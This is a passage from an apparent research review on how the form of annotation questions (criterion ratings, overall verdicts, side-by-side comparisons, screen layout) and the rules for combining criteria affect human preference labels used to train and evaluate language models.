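HUMAINE participants could answer "tie" to any question. They did so 65 per cent of the time on trust, ethics and safety, but only 10 per cent on the overall winner. Tie rates on the other criteria fell in between. On communication style, the rate was between 17 and 20 per cent in every age group. On core task performance, it rose from 32 per cent among people aged 18 to 34 to 39 per cent among those 55 and over.

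About nine in ten participants had an overall favorite, but about two-thirds saw no difference in trustworthiness between the chatbots. This is evidence against the strongest version of the halo effect, in which overall preference decides every other judgment, because most participants would then have rated their favorite as more trustworthy. A weaker halo effect could still have influenced those who did see a difference.

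Petrova and colleagues suggest two reasons for the ties. The models may have become similarly safe, or ordinary conversations may give people too little evidence to judge. Participants chose their own topics, and a chat about recipes or football rarely tests a chatbot's ethics. Either way, giving trust a large weight in a combination rule has no effect on most comparisons, because a tie adds nothing to either side.

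Each person's verdicts in HUMAINE fit their criterion judgments nearly as closely as in MultiPref. In a later release of HUMAINE data with 30,425 comparisons, Pan and colleagues found that participants preferred the dominated chatbot in 0.9 per cent of the cases where the rule gave a prediction and the verdict was firm. When three criteria favored one chatbot and the fourth favored the other, participants preferred the one with a single criterion in its favor in 3.9 per cent of cases. But about one in six firm verdicts came from people whose four answers conflicted or were all ties, compared with 7 per cent in MultiPref. HUMAINE participants therefore chose a winner more often than MultiPref annotators did when their criterion judgments didn't determine one. They may have been weighing the criteria, or they may have cared about something that wasn't on the form. Petrova and colleagues mention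 creativity, humor and empathy as possibilities.

Pooled over thousands of people, the criteria do give different rankings. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first of the 28 models on all of them, but most others moved:

- Grok 3 ranked 2nd on core task performance and 8th on both communication style and interaction fluidity.
- Magistral Medium ranked 2nd on interaction fluidity, 7th on core task performance and 12th on trust, ethics and safety.
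- DeepSeek V3 ranked 2nd overall and 5th on core task performance.

If every criterion repeated the verdict, the five rankings would be the same apart from chance. Chance could explain some of the differences, because many models in the lower half had nearly equal scores, and the trust ranking is based only on the minority of comparisons that were not ties. A change from 2nd to 8th is harder to explain by chance. So the individual judgments may partly reflect a halo effect and still contain enough separate information to show, when many are combined, what a model is good at.

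### What overall verdicts leave out

The MultiPref audit tests whether verdicts follow the criteria that an annotator has just considered, but people who give only a verdict may never consider those criteria. To study such verdicts, Hosking and colleagues had one group of crowdworkers mark 900 outputs, mainly from language models, for ten types of error. A separate group scored the same outputs from 1 to 5 for overall quality, using whatever standards they liked.

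The researchers then fitted a lasso regression, which estimates how much each type of error lowers the overall score and sets very small effects to zero. Six of the ten types had an effect. Refusing a reasonable request had the largest effect, while factual errors and misrepresenting the source text had much smaller ones. The four types with no effect, including harmful content, each appeared in fewer than 1 per cent of outputs, so we can't tell from these data whether people would have minded them.

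The small weight on factual errors has at least three possible causes. People may not mind such errors much, they may not notice them unless told to look, or noisy error labels may make the weight look smaller than it is. Annotators agreed less about factual errors than about any other type (0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, against 0.94 for refusals), and random mistakes in a predictor make its estimated effect smaller. The experiment with tone suggests that failing to notice errors explains much of the small weight, because even people who were looking for them missed many.

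In the same experiment, overall quality scores had a correlation of 0.68 with ratings of assertiveness. Hosking and colleagues point out that causation could run in either direction, since a good answer may sound more confident. But if part of the correlation comes from a bias toward confident answers, that bias will raise both overall verdicts and truthfulness ratings from the same kind of annotator, so splitting the question into criteria won't remove it.

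The models in that study are old and made mistakes that current ones rarely make. Newer work examines qualities that users may not be able to judge well. *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support, used two AI judges to score 8,930 chatbot responses on nine dimensions. The dimensions under "soothe" and "reframe" were present in 68 to 93 per cent of responses, and three under "endorse" in 19 to 40 per cent. A user's choice of which of two replies felt better records none of this. The frequencies show that a single preference can leave out a lot, but not which of these qualities users overlook.

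An overall verdict also doesn't record whether the losing response was acceptable. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people in Malaysia to mark responses to locally relevant prompts as acceptable or not. Three people judged the three responses to each prompt. For 85 of the 107 prompts (79 per cent), a majority accepted at least two responses, so choosing one winner would have discarded an acceptable answer. One example is the date of Malaysia's independence, which could be 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed.

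Chua and colleagues see this as a sign of several coexisting points of view. The 79 per cent figure doesn't establish that, because participants accepted 65 per cent of all responses. If each person had accepted each response at random with that probability, about 80 per cent of prompts would still have had two or more majority-approved responses. The written justifications are better evidence for different points of view. The figure does support the simpler point that a response can be second best and still be acceptable, a distinction that comparisons don't record.

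### Agreement on criteria, totals and verdicts

A developer would have a good reason to collect criterion judgments if annotators agreed more about separate criteria than about overall verdicts. The most detailed recent figures come from education. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues, 2026) analyzes human grades for 631 answers by German students to eight tasks in economics and medicine. Two to five trained raters graded each answer against a rubric of mostly yes-or-no items.

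Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement between raters, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Across the eight tasks, alpha ranged from 0.57 to 0.75 for the total score, but it was below 0.5 for many single criteria. It was only 0.04 for whether an answer about energy saving reached a clear conclusion, largely because one rater applied the criterion differently. Whether the student had made a serious attempt was the only economics criterion on which raters clearly agreed more than on the total score, and they did so in only three of the four economics tasks.

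Baumartz and colleagues take this to mean that the raters agree more on a holistic assessment than on its parts. But no rater gave a holistic assessment. The total is the average of the criterion scores, and averages tend to agree better for arithmetical reasons. Suppose there are K criteria with equally spread scores, and write

- a for the correlation between two raters' scores on the same criterion
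- b for the correlation between one rater's score on one criterion and the other rater's score on another
- c for the correlation between a single rater's scores on two criteria.

The correlation between the two raters' totals is then

R = (a + (K − 1)b) / (1 + (K − 1)c)

With six criteria and values of 0.35, 0.25 and 0.30 for a, b and c, R is 0.64. Although neither rater has made an overall judgment, they agree much better on the total than on any single criterion because their mistakes on separate criteria partly cancel out.

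A private halo effect would make each rater's own scores more alike without bringing the two raters closer together, so c would rise while a and b stayed the same. In the formula, if c rises to 0.6, R falls to 0.40. The totals agree much better than the criteria, which suggests that private impressions had a limited influence on these trained raters. This inference is weaker because when a rater decided that a student had made no serious attempt, every other criterion received the lowest score, and these shared zeros also raise agreement on the total.

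Agreement between raters seems to depend more on how a criterion is worded than on whether it covers part of an answer or the whole. In a medical task about breathing problems on Mount Everest, alpha was 0.97 for an item asking whether the student had listed a particular measure for acute care, 0.44 for the coherence of the same answers, and 0.72 for the total score. Raters can check whether an answer mentions a treatment, but they have to interpret what "coherent" means.

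The figures for verdicts come from different data, so they are only roughly comparable with these. *Diverging Preferences* uses a weighted kappa, where 1 is again perfect agreement and 0 is chance. It was 0.27 for MultiPref's overall comparisons and 0.39 for preferences derived from HelpSteer2's helpfulness ratings. Annotators disagreed about which response was better, with at least one holding more than a slight preference, on about 39 per cent of MultiPref pairs and 24 per cent of HelpSteer2 pairs. On 11 per cent of MultiPref pairs and 15 per cent of HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one annotator who thought it was significantly better. Two competent AI responses are probably harder to separate than a good student essay and a bad one, so the lower kappas don't show that verdicts are worse than totals.

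The researchers also read samples of the disputed pairs and labeled the likely causes, often more than one per pair.

| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

The people who assigned these labels agreed moderately with one another, with a kappa of about 0.6, so the exact percentages are uncertain. But errors are far from the main cause, and most of the other causes are matters of taste or interpretation. MultiPref's form has no question about length or format, so an annotator who likes short answers has to express that under "helpfulness", if anywhere. Two annotators can therefore give opposite criterion judgments while agreeing completely about what each response contains. This may account for some of the 29 per cent in the audit.

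Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that one annotator may understand "helpful" as informative, another as emotionally supportive and a third as actionable. Averaging their ratings combines answers to three different questions. A broad criterion like this is itself a small overall verdict with hidden trade-offs, and asking for it separately does little to make annotators agree.

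They also argue that many annotations don't express a settled preference. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people will answer questions on which they have no opinion, and may give a different answer a few months later. In other cases, people form a preference on the spot from whatever catches their attention. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for annotators who gave inconsistent answers in two datasets of human feedback. Removing the most inconsistent ones changed the majority judgment of whether a prompt was harmful in 18.6 per cent of cases and moved average ratings by 13 points on a 100-point scale. Removing annotators at random would also change some close majorities, but would be unlikely to shift the averages that far in one direction.

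This limits what we can conclude from the 0.6 per cent figure. An annotator who forms a preference only while reading will probably give criterion judgments that match it, since they give all their answers within the same few minutes. Agreement between those answers shows that the annotator was consistent at the time, but not whether they would give the same answers a month later.

Ghafouri and colleagues don't claim that all preference data has this problem. They expect people to have stable preferences when one response is clearly better, and someone who picks the same response 75 per cent of the time has a weak preference that is still worth recording. To find out which answers are stable, they recommend repeating some items in a later session and rewording others. But these checks can't detect differences in how annotators interpret a criterion. Someone who always takes "helpful" to mean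 "informative" will give the same answers every time, so researchers also have to ask annotators how they interpreted the criterion.

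## How the form of the question changes the judgment

Annotators usually reach an overall verdict by comparing two responses, but they often rate separate criteria on one response at a time. If the labels then differ, the cause could be the split into criteria, the loss of the side-by-side view, or both.

A developer could ask about the two sunset answers in four ways.

| | One response at a time | Two responses side by side |
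|---|---|---|
| One overall question | "How good is A, from 1 to 7?" | "Which is better?" |
| Several criteria | "How accurate is A? How clear is it?" | "Which is more accurate? Which is clearer?" |

A study that sets "Which is better?" against accuracy and clarity ratings of single responses changes both things at once.

### Lawyers scoring and comparing the same kinds of document

JudgmentBench has this problem, though it is also the most careful recent comparison of the two methods. Yang and colleagues wanted documents whose order of quality was known without using either method. They took 30 tasks, such as drafting questions for a first client interview, from a private benchmark built by Harvey, a legal AI company. For each task, they prompted Claude Opus 4.6 to write documents at three levels (excellent, good and intermediate) on six dimensions: analytical depth, precision, completeness,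 clear reasoning, willingness to take a position, and nuance.

Each task had 50 documents at each level, and each lawyer saw one randomly chosen document from each level. The differences between levels were deliberately modest. When an AI judge compared documents from neighboring levels, it picked the one from the higher level about two-thirds of the time.

The 51 lawyers produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons.

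| | Comparisons | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Win rate of the higher-level document | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgment | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

The win rate is the share of single judgments that favor the higher-level document. Equal rubric scores count as half a win, while the comparisons allowed no ties. This difference shouldn't favor either method, because a lawyer with no preference who picks at random will choose the higher-level document half the time.

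To calculate the rank correlation, Yang and colleagues pooled all the judgments on a task. They averaged the rubric scores at each level and fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the comparisons. They then ranked the three levels and compared the ranking with the intended one. A correlation of 1 means the order is the same, and −1 means it is reversed.

Pooling makes the two methods look much further apart than they are for a single judgment. About 17 lawyers compared each pair of levels on each task. If each is independently right 66.9 per cent of the time, a majority of 17 is right about 93 per cent of the time. The actual pooled comparisons were similar, putting excellent above intermediate on 97 per cent of tasks, good above intermediate on 93 per cent and excellent above good on 83 per cent. The pooled rubric scores gave the same orderings on 57, 60 and 53 per cent of tasks. Adding lawyers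 would not necessarily improve the rubric results, because if a rubric awards all three levels about the same number of points, a larger sample only measures those similar scores more precisely.

Most rubric items failed to separate the levels. For every item that awards points, Yang and colleagues compared each scored document at one level with each scored document at another, and about three-quarters of these comparisons were ties. Excellent documents earned more points than intermediate ones in only 14 per cent of comparisons, and fewer in 10.5 per cent. Total scores were spread across the whole range, so the lawyers weren't simply giving everything top marks.

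Deductions for faults don't explain the result for human graders either, because removing them changed little. They mattered much more when GPT-5.4 did the grading. It gave higher-level documents more points but also deducted more from them. It ranked excellent documents above intermediate ones on 37 per cent of tasks with the deductions and 83 per cent without them.

The rubrics may have measured something other than what the prompt varied. In a sample of 84 rubric items, 80 per cent matched one of the six dimensions, but most of those were about completeness, and a document can satisfy such items and still lack nuance. The intended order also comes only from the prompt. If an "intermediate" document gives the client everything the task requires, a tie with the "excellent" one could be the right grade.

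### How much of the advantage comes from length

The higher-level document was longer in 99.3 per cent of the comparisons, so a lawyer who always picked the longer document would have scored almost perfectly. The real lawyers clearly didn't do this, but even a mild preference for length would have raised their win rate.

To test this, Yang and colleagues brought back 12 of the lawyers and reversed the lengths. They kept each excellent document and had the same AI model replace the shorter lower-level document with a new one that was longer than the excellent document by the same margin. If the excellent document had 1,500 words and the intermediate one had 1,000, the target for the new intermediate one was 2,000. Across 300 matched comparisons, the excellent documents' win rate fell from 70.3 per cent to 43.7 per cent.

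The team split the original advantage into a part L that goes with length and a part Q for everything else:

before = 50% + Q + L
after = 50% + Q − L

Subtracting the second line from the first gives 2L = 26.7 points, so L is 13.3 and Q is 7.0. Length therefore accounts for about 66 per cent of the original 20.3-point advantage over chance. The 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, from about 44 to 94 per cent.

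This calculation assumes that being longer helps the excellent document as much as being shorter hurts it, and that nothing else about the pair changes. The second assumption is doubtful. A model told to write twice as much may add padding, but it may also add useful analysis, in which case some lawyers who switched were rewarding a better document. Yang and colleagues therefore say that the advantage is associated with length, and do not call it a bias.

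If the same share applied to all the comparisons, their win rate without the effect of length would be about 56 per cent, not much above the rubrics' 54.2. This is only a rough guide, because length may have raised the rubric scores too. A longer document has more room for the items on the list.

The win rate was 64 per cent for the quarter of pairs with the smallest difference in word count and 66 per cent for the quarter with the largest, which fits less well with a strong effect of length. Perhaps lawyers notice which document is longer, but the size of the difference doesn't affect their choice.

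The most experienced lawyers followed the intended order least. Those with at least 20 years of practice picked the higher-level document in 56 per cent of comparisons, compared with 74 per cent for those with four to seven years. The most experienced lawyers may have been less impressed by length, but there were only seven of them.

Yang and colleagues do not claim that comparisons are better than rubrics in general. They tested one set of rubrics, on documents whose six qualities rose and fell together, while real legal work is often thorough but unclear, or precise but shallow. They also tested mixed documents, and comparisons still did better, but only GPT-5.4 judged those. They didn't train models on either kind of label, and they say that rubrics remain useful for finding out what is wrong with a document.

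It is also unclear why the comparisons did better. People may find it easier to judge two documents together than one alone, or an overall question may let lawyers count qualities that the rubric leaves out. Separating these explanations would require some lawyers to compare two documents item by item and others to give single documents an overall score.

### Rating and comparing with the same overall question

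*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023), an older study, asked for overall judgments throughout and changed only how annotators gave them. It used 500 pairs of responses from Alpaca-7B, a small language model. Thirteen crowdworkers rated single responses from 1 to 7, while another thirteen saw the responses in pairs and chose the better one or "equal". Both groups had the same guidelines, which mentioned accuracy, coherence and harmlessness. The researchers pooled three people's answers for each rating and each comparison, then checked whether the ratings implied the same result as the comparisons.

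The paper reports that the two disagreed in 58 per cent of human cases, although its table of human results implies 59.4 per cent.

| Ratings against comparisons | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Both favor the same response | 27.3% |
| Both give a tie | 13.3% |
| One gives a tie and the other picks a winner | 45.0% |
| They favor opposite responses | 14.2% |

Only about a quarter of the disagreements are outright reversals, and the rest involve a tie. Ties are common with ratings because about 80 per cent of responses scored above 4, so two decent responses can easily get the same score.

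The 58 per cent is also hard to interpret without a baseline, since annotators disagree even when they all answer the same question. Bansal and colleagues compared a fourth annotator's comparisons with the majority of the other three, giving a full point for a match and half a point when only one side said "equal". Agreement was 62.7 per cent. Scoring the ratings against the comparisons in the same way gives 40.6 + 45.0/2, or 63.1 per cent. By this measure, ratings agreed with comparisons about as well as different annotators' comparisons agreed with each other.

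The form of the question could still have had some effect. Both labels in the 63.1 per cent figure pool three people's answers, and two pooled labels should agree more often than a pooled label and one person's answer. But the headline figure reflects ties and ordinary disagreement more than the difference between rating and comparing. The labels were also very noisy. If the ratings and comparisons had been unrelated, but with the same proportions of ties and wins, they would have agreed 56 per cent of the time.

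People don't always agree with themselves either. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbots that remember their users, ten participants returned after three days and repeated some of their comparisons without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 cases, or 68 per cent. Judgments can therefore change considerably even when the form of the question stays the same, though this isn't an exact baseline for crowdworkers in 2023 because the responses were of a different kind.

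Bansal and colleagues also tried a third form, in which annotators saw two responses side by side and rated each from 1 to 7. The question and scale were the same as for the separate ratings, but the two sets of results still disagreed in 58 per cent of cases. The researchers think people look at different qualities when they see a second response. That is plausible, but they would need to repeat the separate ratings with new annotators to know how much of the disagreement is noise.

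Some annotators explained their answers, and one example suggests how seeing two responses together might change the judgment. The prompt asked for a fill-in-the-blank question that obeyed a long list of rules, and neither response followed them all. Two of the three people who compared the responses chose the longer one, and one of them called the other "kind of boring". Three people who rated the longer response alone gave it 1 or 2 out of 7 for breaking the rules, while the shorter one got 4 or 5 from its raters. Annotators may consider which response is more interesting when they compare two, but may check a single response against the instructions.

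A single example can't establish a pattern, and this one runs counter to the paper's summary. Bansal and colleagues say there that raters favored denser responses, while people making comparisons favored accuracy.

### Testing a model with the form that trained it

Bansal and colleagues then trained reward models on each kind of label. GPT-3.5-Turbo supplied the training labels because human ones would have cost too much. For each new prompt, Alpaca-7B wrote 64 responses and the reward model picked one. People then judged the picked responses against those of a stronger model, some with ratings and some with comparisons. The table gives the increase in win rate over Alpaca-7B without a reward model.

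| How people judged the responses | Reward model trained on ratings | Reward model trained on comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | +5.0 points | +4.3 points |
| Comparisons | +5.3 points | +11.2 points |

Each system did better under its own form of evaluation, but the difference was sizable only under comparisons. With 553 prompts, the 0.7-point gap under ratings could easily be due to chance.

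The pattern was clearer when GPT-3.5-Turbo was the evaluator. In one test with a different reward model, the system trained on ratings led by 5.7 points when the evaluator gave ratings and trailed by 3.4 when it made comparisons. A similar reversal appeared when the team converted the ratings into pairs and trained both reward models with the same loss, so the choice of loss doesn't explain it. However, GPT-3.5-Turbo had also provided the training labels, and its quirks in each form may have been the same in training and evaluation. A developer who trains and tests with comparisons could overestimate the improvement for the same reason, and a second test with ratings would be an easy way to check.

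### Changing one thing at a time

The study that best separates the two effects is on machine translation. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) had professional translators judge news translations in three ways. In the first, they saw one translation at a time and marked each error with a category, such as accuracy or style, and a severity. A fixed rule turned the marks into a score. In the second, they marked errors the same way but saw two translations side by side. In the third, they saw two translations and said only which was better and by how much, or that the two were about the same. The same three people judged each translation in all three ways.

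| Form | Agreement, Chinese to English | Agreement, English to German | Ties, Chinese to English | Ties, English to German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors, one translation at a time | 0.22 | 0.23 | 7% | 7% |
| Errors, side by side | 0.25 | 0.36 | 17% | 12% |
| Overall choice, side by side | 0.24 | 0.24 | 19% | 16% |

Agreement here is Krippendorff's alpha for which translation is better. Showing the translations side by side instead of separately raised agreement by 0.12 for English to German and by 0.03 for the other language pair. Replacing the error marks with an overall choice, while keeping both translations on the screen, lowered it by 0.12 and 0.01 respectively. For English to German, the two effects almost cancelled out. A study that compared only separate error marking with side-by-side overall choices would have found a difference of 0.02 or less for each pair, and might have concluded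 that the form of the question hardly matters.

The criteria may not be the cause of the weak rubric results in JudgmentBench, since the translators agreed most when they had both the detailed error marks and the side-by-side view. But their agreement doesn't show that they were right, and marking errors in a translated sentence is a narrower task than grading a legal memo.

Song and colleagues also counted how often two forms gave the same result for a pair of translations, including ties. When only the display changed, the forms agreed in 62 per cent of cases for Chinese to English and 65 per cent for English to German. When only the question changed, they agreed in 63 per cent of cases for both language pairs. When both the display and the question changed, agreement fell to 57 and 54 per cent, respectively. The researchers did not repeat any form to measure its agreement with itself,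 so the drop is more informative than the percentages themselves.

Rating one response at a time can create differences that aren't there. When two translations contained the same mistake, translators who saw them separately marked it in both only 27 per cent of the time for Chinese to English and 45 per cent for English to German. When they saw the translations together, they marked it in both 67.5 and 79 per cent of the time. A mistake marked in one translation and missed in the other makes the second look better, which probably explains why separate marking produced so few ties.

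Seeing translations side by side may not explain all of the improvement. Marking also became more consistent between translations that had never appeared side by side, by about 20 points for Chinese to English and 18 for English to German, roughly half the improvement for those that had. Song and colleagues suggest that practice at comparing sharpened the translators' standards. Another year of experience could have had the same effect, since the team collected the one-at-a-time marks in 2023, for a different purpose, and the rest in 2024.

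The form mattered much less for averages. All three forms ranked the two systems in the same order for nine of the ten pairs of translation systems compared, and the reversal in the tenth was small enough to be chance. A company that only wants to know which of two models is better can therefore probably use the cheapest form. Here that was the overall choice, which cost about two-thirds as much as marking errors one translation at a time. But preference training uses the labels on individual pairs of translations, where the forms disagreed far more often.

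### Question order and screen layout

Rating individual criteria first may change an annotator's overall verdict. Survey researchers call it a part–whole effect when a question about part of something changes the answer to a question about the whole. An annotator who has just rated accuracy may give it extra weight in the verdict because it is fresh in their mind, or may leave it out because they feel they have already given their opinion on it.

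In several recent projects, annotators judge specific qualities or passages before giving an overall verdict. The six annotators in *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) compared coding answers on seven dimensions, such as clarity and tone, before giving an overall preference. For *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026), annotators scored each response alone on qualities such as factual grounding and safety, then compared the responses as a whole. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators highlight the passages they like and dislike, and the guidelines also instruct them to consider those highlights when choosing a winner.

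None of these projects tried the reverse order, and no published experiment seems to have randomly varied the order for chatbot responses. The order matters for interpreting the earlier finding that annotators' verdicts almost never contradict their own criterion judgments. People who have just filled in the criteria may feel they ought to choose the response they marked higher, while someone asked only for a verdict has no earlier answers to be consistent with.

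In the closest experiment with human annotators, *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 917 people to five versions of the same task. In each version, three people judged whether each of the same 3,000 tweets contained hate speech and whether it contained offensive language. All five versions used the same definitions.

| Layout | Judged offensive | Judged hate speech |
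|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

The single screen produced the fewest labels of both kinds. Kern and colleagues suspect this layout is also the most common in practice, because it needs the fewest clicks. Annotators could tick one box and move on without thinking much about the other, whereas separate screens make them answer each question.

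The order of the questions had a smaller effect. Annotators labeled slightly more tweets as hate speech when that question came before the one about offensive language, whether they answered both questions tweet by tweet or in two batches, one for each question. Order made a clear difference to the offensive language labels only when the questions were in separate batches, and Kern and colleagues suggest that annotators were tired by the second batch. They also describe an earlier study with a larger effect, in which annotators labeled 46.6 per cent of tweets as hate speech when asked about it first and 39.3 per cent when asked about it second.

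Kern and colleagues then trained a separate language model on the labels from each layout. The model trained on single-screen labels was the least accurate at detecting offensive language, with a balanced accuracy of 0.77, compared with 0.79 to 0.80 for the others. But models didn't do better when the test labels came from the same layout as their training labels. This differs from what Bansal and colleagues found for ratings and comparisons, perhaps because moving a question to another screen is a smaller change than replacing ratings with comparisons.

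Kern's experiment doesn't directly test a part–whole effect, because neither question asks for an overall verdict that includes the other. But it shows that layout alone can change how often annotators assign a label by several percentage points. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) similarly concludes from decision-making tasks that human feedback reflects the interface used to collect it as well as people's preferences.

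AI annotators are sensitive to order too. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, four OpenAI models scored business models on eight criteria. Changing the order of the criteria shifted the scores significantly on all eight for the two older models, on five for GPT-5 and on four for GPT-5-mini.

*Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026), also about AI annotators, notes that repeating a task in the same form shows whether the labels are reproducible, but only changing the form shows whether they depend on the design. The same distinction applies to people, so a good test for preference data would need both. Researchers could randomly ask one group of annotators for a verdict alone, a second for criteria and then a verdict, and a third for a verdict and then criteria, with everyone viewing the same pairs side by side. A fourth group, also asked only for a verdict, would show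 how much the labels vary when the form stays the same.

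## Rules for combining criteria into one label

After annotators have rated each criterion, the developer needs a rule that turns the ratings into a label. Most sensible rules agree when one response is at least as good on every criterion, but they often disagree on conflict pairs.

### Seven rules applied to one pair

Suppose a user asks how to clear a drain with a chemical cleaner. Response A gives the right steps in a few clear sentences but has no safety warnings. Response B covers gloves, fresh air and which products never to mix, but it is longer, a little harder to follow, and wrong about a minor detail. An annotator rates both on a scale from 0 to 4.

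| | Accuracy | Safety | Clarity | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 4 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Response B | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| A's lead | +1 | −4 | +1 | +1 |

| Rule | Result | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | A scores 2.5 and B scores 2.75 | B |
| Chosen weights (accuracy 0.5, safety 0.1, clarity 0.2, brevity 0.2) | A scores 3.2 and B scores 2.7 | A |
| Majority of criteria | A leads on three, B on one | A |
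| Strict priority, accuracy first | A leads on accuracy | A |
| Veto on any response with less than 2 for safety | A is out | B |
| All criteria must reach 2 | Only B passes | B |
| Pareto dominance | Each response leads on something | None |

Under the two weighted rules, the winner depends only on the weight given to safety. A's weighted lead is w_accuracy + w_clarity + w_brevity − 4w_safety, which equals 1 − 5w_safety because the weights add up to 1. A wins if the safety weight is below 0.2, and B wins if it is above 0.2.

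Safety affects the score more than its weight suggests, because the responses are four points apart on it and only one point apart on everything else. If the annotator had rated safety on a 0-or-1 scale, A would win by 0.5 under equal weights, even though no one's opinion had changed. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) draws the same distinction between the importance a weight is meant to express and its effect on the score, which also depends on the gap between the responses.

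Counting the criteria each response wins avoids this problem by ignoring the size of each lead, but it can produce a cycle. Suppose three responses have ratings of (3, 2, 1), (2, 1, 3) and (1, 3, 2) on three criteria. The first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each by two criteria to one. Pooled votes can form the same kind of cycle.

Strict priority uses a lower-ranked criterion only to break ties on the criteria above it. HelpSteer2's preference guidelines work roughly this way. The rule suits whole-number ratings from one annotator, where ties are common. Averages tie less often, so if accuracy ranked above safety, a lead of a third of a point on accuracy after averaging three annotators' ratings would outweigh a four-point gap on safety.

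A veto depends on the level of a rating, so no set of weights can reproduce it. Suppose one response gets 1 for safety and 4 for everything else, while its rival gets 2 for safety and 0 for everything else. The veto rules out the first response, so the rival wins. If both safety ratings rise by two points, the veto no longer applies, and the first response wins under equal weights. But the gaps between the responses haven't changed, so any weighted sum would favor the same response in both cases.

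Under the all-must-pass rule, a response fails if it scores below the pass mark on any criterion. The rule labels a pair only if exactly one response passes, so with a pass mark of 3 the drain pair would get no label. Pareto dominance gives no label to any conflict pair, which avoids having to defend a trade-off but discards those pairs.

A developer who keeps the criterion judgments can rerun any combining rule later with different settings. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a developer can recover the preferred response from checklist labels and weights, but not the checklist from the preference.

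### Testing whether a rubric settles the winner

A developer may be unsure of the exact weights but still willing to rule some out. Pan and colleagues turn this into a test of whether a rubric determines a winner. The developer first defines the permitted weights, for example by setting a minimum and maximum for each criterion. A computer then finds the smallest and largest values of

Σ_k w_k d_k

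over all permitted weights, where d_k is A's lead on criterion k. If both values are positive, A wins whichever permitted weights the developer uses. If both are negative, B wins. Otherwise the rubric doesn't settle the matter, and the test gives no verdict.

In the drain example, suppose each weight must lie between 0.1 and 0.4. A's lead then ranges from −1 to +0.5, so there is no verdict. If the developer also requires a weight of at least 0.25 for safety, the range shrinks to between −1 and −0.25, and B wins. Narrowing the permitted weights can settle more pairs, but it cannot reverse a verdict that the wider set supported.

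If the test allows zero weights, it can fail to give a verdict even when one response dominates, because all the weight could go to criteria on which the two responses tie. Pan and colleagues therefore recommend setting a positive minimum for every weight or applying Pareto dominance directly.

Their example is a question about how to get to campus. One response names two ways to travel and mentions the cost, which satisfies the first two of four criteria. The other picks a single option and stays within 12 words, which satisfies the last two. If the first two criteria have weights of 0.35 each and the last two have 0.15 each, the first response wins by 0.70 to 0.30. If the weights are swapped, it loses by the same margin. The rubric lists the criteria but doesn't rule out either set of weights, so it gives no reason to prefer either response.

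### Permitted weights on human judgments

Pan and colleagues tried the method on the 30,425 HUMAINE comparisons mentioned earlier, which have four criteria. They let each weight range from 0.2 to 0.4. The four minimums add up to 0.8 of the total, leaving 0.2 to place anywhere. In the worst case for a chatbot, all the spare weight goes to its weakest criterion.

Suppose a chatbot wins three criteria and loses one. If a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, the minimum weights give it a lead of 0.2 × (3 − 1) = 0.4. Putting the spare weight on the lost criterion reduces that lead by 0.2, so its smallest possible lead is +0.2 and it gets the verdict. If it wins two criteria, loses one and ties one, its smallest possible lead is 0, and the test gives no verdict. The permitted weights therefore settle only one kind of conflict, three criteria against one.

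The next table adds a third step, in which equal weights also settle the two-against-one cases. The error rate is the share of firm verdicts in which the participant preferred the other chatbot. The last row shows Pan and colleagues' totals for equal weights minus their totals for the narrower rule.

| Pattern of criterion judgments | Share of all comparisons | Errors among firm verdicts | Error rate |
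|---|---|---|---|
| One chatbot dominates | 78.0% | 196 of 22,437 | 0.9% |
| Three criteria against one | 2.5% | 28 of 723 | 3.9% |
| Two against one, with one tie | 7.3% | 263 of 2,002 | 13.1% |

Each step labels more comparisons but has a higher error rate on the ones it adds. This is easy to miss in the overall error rate, which is still just under 1 per cent for the first two rows together because the easy cases far outnumber the added ones. Pan and colleagues set an error limit of 2.5 per cent in advance. The combined rule met it on an earlier batch of data, but they could not show that the added comparisons would meet it on their own.

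Another version of the rule lets trust, ethics and safety have a weight of up to 0.55, so it withholds a verdict whenever that criterion is the only one favoring the other chatbot. By subtraction again, participants sided with the lone criterion in 14 of 225 such cases (6.2 per cent), compared with 14 of 498 (2.8 per cent) when the lone criterion was one of the other three. The numbers are small, but they suggest that people who see a difference in trustworthiness are more willing to let it override the other criteria.

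All these rates measure agreement with people who had just judged the criteria themselves. The MultiPref audit found far more disagreement when the criterion judgments came from someone else, so pooled ratings will probably have higher error rates.

### AI judges that choose without a rule

When an AI judge is given a list of criteria and asked "Which is better?", it nearly always names a winner, even when the criteria don't determine one. Pan and colleagues built the TradeoffBench test to study this. It contains simple tasks, such as addition and unit conversion, whose answers a program can check exactly on five criteria: correctness, completeness, format, concision and use of a required word. Of its 4,200 pairs, 1,345 are conflict pairs.

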